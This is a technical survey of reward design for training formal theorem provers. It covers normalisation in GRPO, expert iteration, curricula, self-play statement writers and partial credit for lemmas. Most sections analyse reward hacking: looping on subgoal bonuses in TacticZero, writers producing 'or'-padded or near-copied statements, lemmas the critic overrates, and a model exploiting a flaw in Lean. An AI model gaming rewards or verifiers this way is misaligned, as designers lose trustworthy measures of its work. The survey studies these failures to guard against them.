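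Potential-based shaping passes this test because it subtracts the same constant from every policy's value. Partial credit for failures generally fails it, as do most gated bonuses. The theorem therefore does not help a designer choose between these two kinds of reward, but the two lower limits do.

The theorem also does not prove that conflicts will arise for a particular neural network. There are vastly more possible partial proofs than the network has parameters, so it cannot vary its behaviour independently at each one, and the policies it can represent do not include every small variation. Skalse and colleagues give examples of infinite policy sets that also leave out some small variations, and unhackable pairs of rewards exist in some of these sets but not in others. It is still reasonable to expect conflicts in practice.

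For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues' second theorem states that every reward has a non-constant unhackable partner that ranks the policies differently, as long as at least two policies differ in how often they visit each state and take each action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reports that this condition is too weak. Each policy's visit counts form a vector, and these vectors must not all lie on one line.

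A set of two policies shows why, since their visit counts always lie on one line. If the true reward ranks A above B, any other reward is equivalent if it does the same, in conflict if it ranks B above A, and constant if it treats them as equal. With three policies whose visit counts are not on one line, a second reward can give two of them equal value and the third a different value. The 2026 paper calls the omission minor and also proves the first theorem again by a different route. The corrected theorem guarantees only that some unhackable reward exists, not that a designer's chosen bonus is unhackable.

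Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, since it counts any reversal, however small or unlikely. They add that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". In earlier experiments they cite, optimising a hand-built substitute reward led to hacking in five of nine settings. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that substitute rewards hardly ever meet the unhackability standard, and offers a definition for substitutes that correlate with the true reward. For a prover, the practical counterpart is to check whether partial credit correlates with success in the current model's attempts, and whether it still does as training proceeds.

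### Normalisation removes the effect of the weight

The lower limits assume that training maximises average reward. GRPO departs from this by dividing by the standard deviation within each group, so a partial credit of 0.1 among four failures counted as much as a full proof in the first section's example. The weight λ has no effect in such a group unless it is so small that the spread approaches the constant added to the denominator. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) gives this constant as one millionth by default in its training framework. *GDPO* (2026) similarly notes that, for successful samples, reward pairs of (0, 1) and (0, 2) lead to identical advantages.

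On hard theorems, this can change what the prover is trained to do. At a success rate of 1 in 100, groups of eight with no success outnumber those with at least one by about twelve to one. If partial credit varies within an all-fail group, that group produces an update as strong as one from a group with real successes, but driven only by partial credit. A designer who cautiously chose λ = 0.01 gets nearly the same updates from those groups as one who chose λ = 0.5.

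Gated bonuses are affected on easy theorems. If all four proofs succeed and earn 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 and 1, the correct proof without the bonus gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as a failed proof would get alongside three successes. The lower limit of p*/(1 + λ) therefore no longer strictly applies.

Even a shaping reward with a bounded total can dominate training if rewards are normalised step by step. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* treats each step of an attempt as a separate sample, and its code computes one mean and one standard deviation over up to about 200 samples. The code therefore divides by the spread of the individual changes in potential and does not use their sum. The agents collapsed when trained with dense prediction rewards. They were general language-model agents, not provers, but the arithmetic is the same when the steps are tactics.

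The simplest remedy is to stop dividing by the group's standard deviation. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) treats this step as optional and notes that some versions of GRPO leave it out. Without it, the top sample in the all-fail group gets an advantage of 0.075, a tenth of the 0.75 for a real success, so λ again affects the size of the advantage. However, *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that the division acts as an adaptive step size, which would be lost. A compromise is to keep the division but add a larger constant to the denominator. With a constant of 0.1, the advantages are 0.52 for the partial credit and 1.41 for the success.

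GDPO normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, which solves a different problem. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports that the reward with the higher variance dominates when training sums rewards before normalising. In its experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, separate normalisation reached 73.0% on a set of arithmetic word problems and held its peak, while summing first peaked early and declined. But a prover's final reward ought to dominate. Suppose that in a group of four attempts, one proof succeeds, one fails with a partial credit of 0.1 and two fail with nothing. Normalising the sum gives the successful proof 1.72 and the partial one −0.42. Normalising separately, with equal weights, gives both of them 1.15, so the failed proof gets as much reinforcement as the accepted one. A designer who normalises separately therefore has to apply λ after normalising.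 This restores λ's effect in mixed groups, and also in all-fail groups if no later step normalises the weighted sum again.

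## Choosing training problems by difficulty and learning from successes

A designer can avoid these conflicts by leaving the final reward unchanged and changing which theorems the prover practises on. The aim is to find more theorems that the prover proves some of the time.

The choice of theorems still affects what training optimises. Training maximises a weighted average of success rates, in which a theorem's weight depends on how often it comes up. The weights would make no difference if one policy could be best at every theorem. But a network with limited capacity may have to do worse on some theorems to do better on others, and the weights determine which theorems it favours.

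### Expert iteration as reinforcement learning

Expert iteration repeats the following steps.

1. The current model attempts every training theorem one or more times.
2. The proof assistant checks the attempts, and the training program discards the failures.
3. The program adds the accepted proofs to the training data, usually without duplicates.
4. The model trains to reproduce the proofs in the data, and the next round begins.

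The last step is ordinary supervised learning, but the loop as a whole is a form of policy-gradient training, which changes the probability of each sampled output in proportion to its reward. For a theorem x, a policy π and sampled proofs y with reward R(y), the gradient of the average reward is

```
∇ E[R(y)] = E[ R(y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]
```

Since R is 0 for a failed proof, failures contribute nothing to the right-hand side. Each accepted proof contributes ∇ log π(y | x), the same direction as supervised training on that proof. Expert iteration is therefore policy-gradient training with weight 1 on accepted proofs and 0 on the rest. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out the same equivalence for REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, which they use to train a Lean prover.

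The match is exact only for a single update on freshly sampled proofs. In practice, expert iteration makes many updates per round and reuses proofs from earlier versions of the model. Removing duplicates also changes how much each proof contributes to training, because a proof that the model samples seven times then counts only once.

Without a correction of this kind, easy theorems dominate the data. Suppose a prover succeeds 90% of the time on 900 theorems and 5% of the time on another 100, and attempts each theorem eight times. On average it produces 6,480 accepted proofs of the easy theorems and 40 of the hard ones, so 99.4% of the new examples come from theorems on which it needs little further training.

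Bailey and colleagues compared two corrections on 3,323 Lean theorems. Expert iteration stopped attempting a theorem once it had 16 accepted proofs, while REINFORCE ignored any theorem the prover proved in more than half of its current attempts. REINFORCE did slightly better. Late in training, expert iteration found almost no newly provable theorems. Both methods beat CISPO, a close relative of GRPO, and CISPO's outputs quickly lost their variety.

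### Expert iteration in Lean

In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) adapted expert iteration to a language-model prover for Lean. They credit the method to earlier work on board games. Their 774-million-parameter model searched tactic by tactic, expanding up to 512 states per search and sampling eight tactics at each. They started with about 25,000 theorems from Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, and ran one search per theorem in each round. After every round, they trained the same starting model afresh on human-written proofs and all the proofs found so far. They removed duplicates across all rounds, which they found important for stability.

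They then added two sets of statements without proofs. A program generated the first set by combining well-known inequalities into harder ones. One setting controls how deeply it nests the inequalities and another controls how complicated their expressions are, and it produced 100 statements for each of 56 combinations of these settings. The second set was 327 exercises, mostly from textbooks for school competitions, which the team translated into Lean by hand.

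| Model | Mathlib test, 1 attempt | Mathlib test, 64 attempts | miniF2F test, 1 attempt | miniF2F test, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rounds | 56.5% | 73.7% | 25.9% | 33.6% |
| After, Mathlib only | 63.0% | 77.1% | 27.2% | 35.2% |
| After, all three sets | 62.9% | 76.3% | 29.6% | 36.6% |

These figures help show whether training on successes extends what a prover can do or only makes it more reliable. On Mathlib, the Mathlib-only rounds add 6.5 points with one attempt but 3.4 with 64, so part of the gain is reliability. On miniF2F, training on the full set of problems adds 3.7 points with one attempt and still adds 3.0 with 64. This suggests that the model learned to prove some theorems it couldn't prove before, although 3.0 points is only about seven theorems.

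The synthetic inequalities give clearer evidence, because their difficulty is known in advance. The team supplied proofs for 100 easy inequalities with a nesting depth of 1. Expert iteration eventually proved six statements at the greatest depth, 6, although none of the supplied proofs had that depth. A control that ran the same searches without retraining proved none of them. The model progressed through the intermediate depths, as training on each round's successes enabled it to prove slightly harder statements.

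This kind of progress needs problems at every level of difficulty. The prover solved only 100 of the 327 hand-translated exercises, and Polu and colleagues suggest that the set had too few problems of intermediate difficulty. The method also needed a lot of computation for its time, about 2,000 days on an A100 graphics processor for a full run. They estimate, though, that using the same computation only for additional searches would have achieved less on Mathlib.

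### Why theorems of middling difficulty teach most

A prover learns nothing from a theorem that it always or never proves. The benefit in between follows from a simple model. Suppose training can change only one number, z, which shifts probability between successful and failed proofs of a theorem, with success rate p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of p with respect to z is then

```
dp/dz = p(1 − p)
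```

The product p(1 − p) is also the variance of a reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It peaks at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1.

GRPO, however, divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which enlarges the update when successes are rare. Over very large groups, the average update to z becomes √(p(1 − p)), which falls off more slowly as p approaches 0 or 1. In small groups, most very easy or very hard theorems still produce no update. The last column of the table gives the average update to z under GRPO with groups of eight.

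| Success rate p | Reward variance p(1 − p) | Groups of 8 with both outcomes | Average GRPO update to z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 7.7% | 0.026 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 99.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 7.7% | 0.026 |

A theorem with even odds therefore produces an update about 25 times as large as one at either extreme if training does not normalise, and about 18 times as large if it does. The prover can hardly improve on a theorem at p = 0.99, but it has a lot of room to improve on one at p = 0.01, and easier related theorems may help it do so.

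The calculation covers only how fast a prover improves on the theorem it is practising, not how much that practice helps with other theorems, which is what the designer wants. Two theorems with a 50% success rate look equally useful by this measure, even if one introduces a widely applicable technique and the other involves tedious arithmetic.

### Estimating difficulty as the prover improves

A theorem's success rate depends on the current prover, so the designer has to estimate it by sampling and update the estimate as training proceeds. Small samples give poor estimates. A program that dropped every theorem whose first eight attempts failed would lose two-thirds of those with a true success rate of 5%, just as they were becoming useful for training.

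Kripner and Straka choose which theorems NanoProof attempts with a sampling rule they call a matchmaker. After an initial number of attempts at each theorem, the rule lowers the theorem's sampling weight if NanoProof has proved it several times in a row or has never proved it. The theorem remains available, so one that was once too hard can return to regular practice after a success. The rule also lowers the weight of any theorem with a one-tactic proof, since no shorter proof exists.

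Bailey and colleagues instead attempted all 3,323 of their theorems eight times in every round. This keeps every estimate current but requires about 26,600 proof attempts per round. They had already used two other provers to remove easy theorems from the collection.

False statements are a particular problem because they can't be proved and look just like very hard theorems. To find them, the team had a second prover attempt the negation of each candidate eight times, and removed the candidate if any attempt succeeded. They then took a random sample of 5,000 and removed the third that GPT-5 mini judged unprovable. They had instructed GPT-5 mini to count a theorem with contradictory hypotheses as provable, which is logically correct but leaves these defective statements in the training set.

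### Supplying related problems

A sampling rule can only choose among the available theorems. Hubert and colleagues described AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's tactic-searching prover, in *Nature* in 2025. It trained on millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean. Such translations are often imperfect, but a mistranslated problem can still be a valid theorem to practise on. Kripner and Straka, whose matchmaker builds on AlphaProof's, used only 96,967 automatically translated statements.

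For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues training at test time on variants of the target. A variant might be a special case, a simpler version or a step that a proof could use. If the prover proves some variants, it gets a training signal even if every attempt at the target fails. The final reward is unchanged, and success still requires a full proof of the original statement.

Bailey and colleagues note that AlphaProof uses a fixed Gemini model to write the variants. A fixed model cannot learn to exploit a reward, but it also cannot adapt as the prover improves. In their own test with a fixed model, the number of useful practice statements fell as the prover mastered the kinds of problem the model tended to produce. They used a 7-billion-parameter prover to write the statements, so Gemini's variants might have stayed useful for longer.

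Goedel-Prover-V2 (Lin and colleagues, 2025) generates synthetic training problems of increasing difficulty. In principle, these fill the gaps that limited the hand-translated exercises. The system also learns to correct its own proofs using Lean's feedback, so its high score on miniF2F can't be attributed to the graded problems alone.

### Models that write their own training statements

The next step is to train the statement writer too. Work in Isabelle suggests that new statements can help a prover improve. Dong, Mahankali and Ma (2024), in *Formal Theorem Proving by Rewarding LLMs to Decompose Proofs Hierarchically*, found that plain reinforcement learning did not improve a prover that had already trained on human proofs of the same theorems. The prover did improve when it could also propose and prove its own lemmas, and 37.7% of the lemmas it proved in training were new. It was also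 rewarded for its lemmas, so the comparison does not separate the effect of new statements from that of partial credit.

STP (Dong and Ma, 2025) trains a prover and a statement writer together. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) describes the writer as starting from an existing theorem and learning to produce new ones that the current prover can only just prove. Minimo (Poesia and colleagues, 2024) does this without any human mathematics beyond the axioms. Its writer generates statements under constraints that keep them well formed, and its prover learns from scratch.

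Bailey and colleagues built a system of this kind called Self-Guided Self-Play, or SGS. In each round, the writer sees every theorem that the prover has not yet proved and writes one simpler, related statement for each. The prover makes eight attempts at the new statement. If s is the share that succeed, the writer's reward is

```
R_writer = (1 − s) · Q    if s > 0 and s is not in the top 30% of the batch
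R_writer = 0              otherwise
```

Q is a quality score, discussed below. The first condition excludes statements the prover never proves, and the second excludes the easiest ones. Among the rest, harder statements receive higher rewards.

The number of attempts affects which difficulty gives the writer the highest average reward. Ignoring Q and the top-30% rule, a statement with true success rate p gives an average reward of (1 − p) − (1 − p)^8, because the writer gets nothing when all eight attempts fail. This is highest at p ≈ 0.26. With 32 attempts, the peak moves to p ≈ 0.11, because at least one success is then more likely even on a hard statement. A designer who adds attempts to measure difficulty more accurately therefore also pushes the writer toward harder statements.

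Some schemes borrow from adversarial training and reward the writer when the prover fails. If the reward is 1 − s with no exception for s = 0, a false Lean statement would earn the highest reward. Such schemes must therefore require at least one successful attempt, or some other evidence that the statement is provable.

### How worthless statements earn the reward

A statement can be provable and of the right difficulty but still teach the prover nothing useful. The following made-up example joins four unrelated claims with "or" (`∨`).

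```lean
theorem filler (n : ℕ) (h : 3 < n) :
    n ^ 2 = 7 * n + 1 ∨ n % 5 = 2 ∨ n ^ 3 < 40 ∨ 2 * n + 1 < n ^ 2 := by
  sorry
```

The last claim holds for every n above 3, so the theorem is true. The prover only has to choose that claim and do some simple algebra. The proof fails whenever the prover chooses one of the other claims, so the writer can adjust the success rate by adding or removing claims. A reward based only on difficulty would be the same for this theorem as for a useful lemma with the same success rate.

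Bailey and colleagues observed this kind of collapse when they removed the quality score. After about four million generated outputs, the writer began producing far more statements that the prover could train on, but their conclusions were long and convoluted. The share with an "or" in the conclusion rose above 80%, compared with less than 10% in the original theorems, and conclusions grew to nearly ten times the original average length. The extra training data did not help the prover with the original theorems.

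Earlier systems had similar difficulties. Chen and Li report that STP uses hand-written filters to remove inelegant, artificially complicated statements, and that Minimo's writer tended to produce longer and more complicated statements instead of deeper ones.

SGS assigns the quality score to a third model, a frozen copy of the original prover that had some additional training in the answer format. It rates each statement as follows:

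- up to 5 points for relevance to the unproved theorem, with 0 for a renamed copy of it;
- up to 2 points for a simple conclusion;
- 1 point if no hypothesis is redundant.

If the conclusion is highly complex, the total score is zero regardless of the other ratings. With this score, conclusions stayed close to those of the original theorems in length and in how often they contained an "or".

The team also tested simpler versions of the system and fitted a curve to each run to estimate the share of theorems it would eventually prove.

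| Version | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Full system | Fitted limit of 67.1% |
| No quality score | Fitted limit of 65.5%; convoluted statements |
| Fixed writer | Worse than the two versions above, better than no writer |
| Writer sees no unproved theorem, no quality score | No better than no writer |

Most of the benefit seems to come from showing the writer a theorem that the prover needs to prove. The quality score raises the fitted limit by 1.6 points, which is not much more than the 1.1-point variation the team found when fitting the curve to different halves of the data. The version with the score was ahead throughout training, which is stronger evidence that the score helps. The collapse is much clearer in the statements than in the solve rates.

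The 7B prover eventually proved more of the 3,323 theorems than the 671B version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, but the larger model had only four attempts per theorem, while the smaller one's total came from a training run on those same theorems that generated 6.3 million outputs. SGS also proved nearly 10% of the 1,346 theorems that the version without a writer never proved. This comparison favours SGS because it includes only theorems that the other version failed to prove, and because SGS generated about twice as many outputs. The experiments started from the model that had learned to exploit the flaw in older versions of Lean, and they used Lean 4.15.0, which still has the flaw. An axiom audit would show whether this affected the totals.

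A quality score also covers only the defects that its designers thought of. The team wrote the rating instructions after noting the defects in the output of a long trial run. The instructions penalise redundant hypotheses but do not mention contradictory ones. A writer could in principle earn the reward by hiding a contradiction that the prover finds only some of the time, although the team does not report this happening. Bailey and colleagues expect that the hardest problems will require a quality model that learns during training. Such a model could adapt to new kinds of worthless statement, but its designers would then need to check its training signal for similar gaps.

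The prover's training method can also stop the writer from learning. When the team trained the prover with CISPO, the prover soon gave nearly the same answer on every attempt, so most statements had a success rate of either 0 or 1. The writer gets no reward for statements at either extreme, so it stopped learning, and the fitted limit was essentially the same as with CISPO alone.

### Rewarding statements for their effect on learning

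If difficulty is a poor guide to what a statement teaches, the designer can try to reward its effect on learning directly. The obvious way is to train a copy of the prover on each new statement and measure the improvement, but this is very expensive. *CompassPlay* (2026) estimates the improvement from gradients instead. Let g be the gradient of the prover's loss on a proof of the new statement, and g_ref the gradient on a reference proof that represents what the prover should learn. A small training step of size η on the new proof changes the reference loss by approximately

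```
decrease in reference loss ≈ η · (g · g_ref)
```

The decrease is large if both proofs push the model's parameters in the same direction. The writer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so a large gradient alone does not raise the reward. Only statements that the prover proves in some but not all attempts are eligible.

This reward produced a different kind of collapse in Lean. The system had no separate set of reference proofs, so it used proofs the prover had already found. It gave the writer one of the proved theorems, called the seed, and used the seed's proof as the reference. The easiest way to match the reference gradient is to copy the seed. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible statements were near-copies, many of them the same theorem with different names. With a plain difficulty reward, the share of near-copies had fallen below 1% by iteration 40.

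The remedy was to multiply the cosine by a novelty factor, which is 1 minus the share of distinct tokens that the new statement and the seed have in common. Near-copies then stayed below 0.5% from iterations 60 to 150. The table compares the average number of theorems proved over iterations 15 to 115 with the number under the difficulty reward alone.

| Writer's reward | Near-copies at iteration 115 | Theorems gained or lost |
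|---|---|---|
| Gradient match only | 71.2% | +3.1 |
| Novelty only | 0% | −7.9 |
| Gradient match × novelty | 0% | +13.6 |

Rewarding novelty alone did worse than rewarding difficulty, so a statement is not necessarily useful just because it differs from the seed. The combined reward did best, but the differences are small for a collection of 3,323 theorems, and each result comes from a single run.

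*CompassPlay* reports that the combined reward reached the difficulty reward's final total with 40% less computation. At iteration 150, however, its total was only 21 theorems higher (2,031 versus 2,010). When progress is slow, a small lead in theorems can look like a large saving in computation. The evidence for the method is stronger in programming, where a fixed external reference set replaced the seed. Over three runs per method, it improved average accuracy over a difficulty reward by 1.5 points on coding questions and 2.7 points on mathematics questions.

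The novelty factor also checks only the wording. A writer could restate the seed in different terms and still score as novel.

### The number of theorems and their variety

Even a perfect count of the theorems a prover can prove would not measure how varied they are. Chen and Li analyse this variety with a graph whose points are theorems. Two theorems can be neighbours only if every prover of the kind under study would have nearly the same success rate on both. A statement writer moves from known theorems to their neighbours, and the prover trains on what the writer finds.

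Their first result gives a condition under which the number of provable theorems grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Roughly, for every finite set of theorems, a large enough share of its members' links must lead to theorems outside the set. The proof also assumes an infinite supply of theorems and a prover that generalises reliably from its training examples. Under these assumptions, growth is exponential even if the writer chooses neighbours at random.

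But the prover could meet this guarantee by learning endless arithmetic problems of increasing complexity. Chen and Li therefore propose a second measure, which counts all theorems within a chosen number of steps of something the prover can prove. Suppose two provers can each prove six theorems, but one prover's theorems all belong to a single cluster while the other's are spread over two. The second prover has more theorems within reach, although both score the same on the usual count.

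They then design a writer that favours neighbours leading to different parts of the graph, and propose learning a numerical representation of theorems to estimate which neighbours do. The graph is hard to build in practice because it is defined using the success rates of every possible prover, which a designer cannot measure. Any substitute based on a learned similarity score would also be a proxy, and a trained writer might exploit it as it exploited the gradient match.

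### Short proofs and unnecessary steps

In all these schemes, the kernel still judges every proof, so the bias lies in which accepted proofs the prover sees most often.

Short proofs are more likely to succeed because they offer fewer chances to make a mistake. If each tactic is correct with probability 0.9, a four-tactic proof succeeds 66% of the time and a twelve-tactic proof 28% of the time. If the model attempts both equally often, the training data will contain more than twice as many short proofs as long ones. The gap can widen as training makes short proofs more likely.

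Polu and colleagues found that the average length of accepted proofs fell from 4.8 tactics to 4.0 over the Mathlib rounds, even though the number of theorems proved rose from 17,390 to 19,476. Selection was not the only cause, because their critic also directed the search toward goals with short expected proofs. AlphaProof explicitly favours short proofs by penalising each tactic.

A shorter proof of the same theorem is often an improvement, but a prover trained on shorter proofs may get little practice at the long arguments that hard theorems tend to need. Polu and colleagues say their prover's main limitation is that it cannot chain more than two or three non-trivial steps, although they do not attribute this to the shorter training proofs. Measuring success separately on theorems whose known proofs are long would help detect such a problem, and some designers add bonuses for rare proofs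 to counteract it.

Accepted proofs can also contain steps that do nothing. Expert iteration, like GRPO, reinforces these steps along with the essential ones. NanoProof removes them before storing a proof by deleting one tactic at a time and checking whether the rest still works. In a representative run, this simplified 59% of the proofs longer than one tactic. The method leaves the reward unchanged and applies only to successful proofs.

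## Giving partial credit for proved subgoals and lemmas

Cleaning up accepted proofs doesn't help with theorems that the prover never proves. For these, proved subgoals are the obvious thing to reward, because the proof assistant can check each one separately.

A prover could earn such a reward in three ways without getting closer to a proof. It could prove true but irrelevant lemmas, such as the small sums in the earlier `hard` example. It could split one easy step into many and collect a bonus for each. Or it could move the whole difficulty into one lemma and leave that lemma unproved:

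```lean
theorem hard (n : ℕ) : difficult_claim n := by
  have key : difficult_claim n ∧ 1 + 1 = 2 := by sorry
  exact key.1
```

The last line is correct given `key`, but proving `key` is as hard as proving the theorem.

### Bonuses for creating and closing subgoals

Wu, Walder and colleagues (2021), in *TacticZero*, trained a small prover for the HOL4 proof assistant without human proofs. At each step, the prover chooses a set of open goals to work on, a tactic and the tactic's arguments. It can return to an earlier set of goals if the current one looks unpromising. The prover was trained with REINFORCE using the following rewards.

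| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Proof of a theorem with an above-average success rate so far | 5 |
| Proof of any other theorem | 15 |
| Attempt ends without a proof | −5 |
| Tactic creates new subgoals | 0.1 |
| Tactic closes a subgoal | 0.2 |
| Anything else, such as an error | −0.1 |

Creating a needless subgoal and closing it earns 0.3 in two steps. Seventeen rounds, or 34 steps, earn 5.1, which exceeds the penalty of 5 for failure. The limit is 50 steps, so an agent could complete 25 rounds and finish with 7.5 − 5 = 2.5 without proving the theorem. Wu and colleagues discount rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, which raises the total to a little under 3 because the penalty comes at the end and shrinks more than the earlier bonuses.

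The stated reason for the penalty is to reduce the agent's tendency to collect reward through irrelevant progress that never leads to a proof. However, on a theorem the agent cannot prove, every attempt receives the same −5 penalty, so the penalty does not change which attempt earns the most. A looping attempt still ends with a total reward of 2.5, while one that tries 50 tactics without effect ends with −10.

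The penalty matters only if the agent has some chance of success. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability p and its step rewards sum to zero. Ignoring the discount, its average reward on a theorem worth 15 is

```
15p − 5(1 − p) = 20p − 5
```

This exceeds the 2.5 from looping only if p is above 37.5%. Without the penalty, looping would earn 7.5 and the threshold would be 50%. The penalty makes looping less attractive, but it has the least effect on the theorems that partial credit is meant to help with. The earlier bound for additive bonuses offers no protection either, because the step rewards can vary by 12.5 over an attempt, which is more than the 10-point difference between proving an easy theorem and failing.

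The formula can also favour adding needless rounds to an attempt that succeeds. One such round before the proof adds about 0.298 to the return after discounting, but it delays the final reward by two steps, which reduces that reward's value by about 2%. This reduction is 0.10 for an easy theorem with a final reward of 5, and 0.2985 for a hard one with a final reward of 15. The extra round therefore increases the total return on easy theorems and leaves it almost unchanged on hard ones.

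All of this follows from the formula, but Wu and colleagues report no looping in training. Their prover had few ways to loop because it could use only nine tactics, none of which let it state its own lemmas, so needless subgoals could come only from unhelpful splits of existing goals. Wu and colleagues also note that repeating a tactic on the same goal eventually changes nothing and brings a penalty of 0.1. Successful searches took 11.7 steps on average, so the trained prover was probably not adding many needless steps to its proofs. That average does not cover failed searches, where looping would earn the most reward.

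The prover solved 132 of 268 test theorems, compared with 112 for three established automatic provers combined. The ablations varied the search strategy but not the rewards, so it is unclear how much the partial credit contributed. The same rewards would be riskier for a current Lean prover, which can write a `have` line for any statement and so can create any number of needless subgoals.

### Multiplying the values of open goals

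The loop increases the total reward because the prover gets a bonus both for creating a subgoal and for closing it. A designer could instead subtract 0.2 for each additional open goal and add 0.2 when the prover closes it. This is potential-based shaping, with a potential of −0.2 times the number of open goals, so the penalty and the bonus cancel. But this potential gives a trivial subgoal the same weight as a very hard one.

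In *QEDCartographer*, Sanchez-Stern, Varghese and colleagues (2024) replaced the count with an estimate of difficulty. They worked in Rocq and wanted to avoid hand-set bonuses. They argue that a prover rewarded for simplifying its goal might learn to run only `exfalso`, which replaces the goal with "False" and usually makes it unprovable. A prover penalised for errors might keep running `simpl`, which cannot fail but may achieve nothing. Both examples are hypothetical and were not observed in a training run.

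Their system gives each open goal a value of γⁿ, where n is the estimated number of steps needed to prove it. The value of a whole proof state is the product of the values of its open goals. During training, the target value for a goal g is

```
V(g) = max over tactics of  γ · V(g_1) · V(g_2) · … · V(g_k)
```

where g_1 to g_k are the goals that the tactic leaves in place of g. A tactic that finishes the goal leaves none, so the product is 1 and the value is γ. With γ = 0.9, a goal one step from completion is worth 0.9. The formula thus favours closing goals without any explicit reward.

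Suppose a state has one open goal worth 0.6, and a tactic adds a needless goal worth 0.9. The value of the state falls to 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Closing the extra goal only restores it to 0.6, so the prover gains nothing by adding and closing such goals. Each extra step also multiplies the value by another factor of 0.9. A first move that adds the needless goal is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.54 = 0.486, so the maximum in the formula comes from the direct route.

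Splitting a step does not increase the reward either, because the product depends on the total number of steps remaining. Moving the difficulty into one goal also doesn't help. If that goal is worth 0.05, the state is worth at most 0.05, no matter how many other, easier goals the prover closes.

This protection depends on accurate estimates. To save time, Sanchez-Stern and colleagues removed from the training set goals whose human proofs took one or two steps, or six or more. The estimator therefore has to extrapolate for subgoals with long proofs, where an overestimate would do the most damage. Training does assign a target value of zero to goals for which every tactic the system suggests produces an error.

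QEDCartographer proved 21.4% of the test theorems in CoqGym, a collection from open-source Rocq projects. Proverbot9001, the strongest earlier system trained only on human proofs, proved 19.8%. QEDCartographer also proved 226 more theorems than a version of Proverbot9001 to which Sanchez-Stern and colleagues had added their other improvements while keeping its original search. These results show that the value estimate helps guide a search. They do not show how well the estimate would work as a reward for training a prover, because a separate model, trained on human proofs, proposes the tactics and never learns from the estimate.

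### Credit for lemmas under an unproved theorem

Dong and colleagues trained an Isabelle prover, ProD-RL, on partial successes. It writes what they call conditional proofs, which can state new lemmas and use them before proving them. The model then tries to prove each lemma separately, possibly with further lemmas. A complete proof forms a tree, with the theorem at the root and each lemma below the proof that uses it. During training, the tree has a maximum depth of three.

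The paper distinguishes local from global correctness. A proof is locally correct if Isabelle accepts it with `sorry` in place of a proof for each lemma it proposes. It is globally correct if those lemmas are also proved, along with any further lemmas their proofs propose. The program can combine attempts, so a lemma proved in one can complete a proof from another.

Suppose the prover writes a locally correct proof of a theorem from lemmas A and B, but proves only B. ProD-RL still gives the proof of B a reward of 1 and trains on it as an example of its own. Each proof in the tree enters training with the weight

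```
w = γ^h · V(l_1) · V(l_2) · … · V(l_k)    if the proof is locally correct
w = 0                                      otherwise
```

where h is the length of the proof, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that penalises long proofs, and l_1 to l_k are the lemmas it proposes. V(l) is a critic's estimate of the probability that the current model will prove lemma l. The weight therefore estimates the chance that the whole subtree will succeed, reduced for length.

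The following made-up values show what this pays for, taking the length factor as 0.9 throughout.

| Proposed lemmas | Critic's estimates | Weight of the proof that proposes them |
|---|---|---|
| Two useful lemmas | 0.8, 0.5 | 0.36 |
| The same plus an irrelevant true lemma | 0.8, 0.5, 0.95 | 0.34 |
| The same with the harder lemma split in two | 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.35 |
| One lemma containing the whole difficulty | 0.05 | 0.045 |
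| The same, but overrated by the critic | 0.6 | 0.54 |

Each extra lemma lowers the weight slightly because it could fail. Splitting a lemma helps only if the parts together are easier to prove than the original. The weakness is in the last row, where the weight uses the critic's estimate even if the model failed to prove the lemma. A model could therefore learn to propose lemmas that look easier than they are. The formula allows this, but Dong and colleagues do not report it happening.

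Training also credits a lemma's proof separately from the decision to propose the lemma. The lemma's statement is part of the proof it was proposed for. If that proof is not locally correct, it gets a weight of zero, and training reinforces only the lemma's proof. In one example, the model was trying to show that the shortest path from a vertex to itself has length 0. It proposed and proved a lemma that no path between two vertices is shorter than the shortest path, but made mistakes in the main proof. The model learned from the lemma's proof but got no credit for proposing the lemma. In such cases, ProD-RL works more like the extra practice theorems of the previous section than like a bonus.

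Dong and colleagues also apply two filters. They discard an example if a proposed lemma directly implies the theorem, which rules out simple restatements. They delete a lemma if the proof still works without references to it. This removes irrelevant lemmas but not needless splits, because a lemma stays if the written proof relies on it, even if a slightly different proof could do without it.

### What ProD-RL gained

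The main tests use theorems from the Archive of Formal Proofs (AFP), a large library of Isabelle proofs. The 2023 set contains only files submitted after the base model's training data cutoff. The table gives pass@16 for the AFP sets and pass@64 for miniF2F.

| Training | AFP test | AFP 2023 | miniF2F test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, without lemmas | 43.4% | 39.4% | 40.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, without lemmas | 42.4% | 37.7% | 38.9% |
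| Supervised, with lemmas | 40.8% | 36.5% | 39.3% |
| ProD-RL | 45.5% | 39.5% | 39.3% |

Reinforcement learning raised the lemma-writing model from 40.8% to 45.5% on the main test and from 36.5% to 39.5% on the newer theorems. But more than half of the first gain, and nearly all of the second, only made up for what the model had lost by learning to propose lemmas. ProD-RL scored 2.1 points higher than supervised training without lemmas on the main test and 0.1 points higher on the newer theorems, which is about two theorems out of 2,000. It scored lower on miniF2F, where Dong and colleagues found that the model failed to propose meaningful lemmas. They suggest that these competition problems may not need a hierarchy of lemmas.

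Dong and colleagues also found that most of the gain on the main test came from easier theorems, whose human proofs had a depth of two or less. On deeper theorems, which most need decomposition, the lemma-writing model and the one without lemmas both had low success rates, with no significant difference between them.

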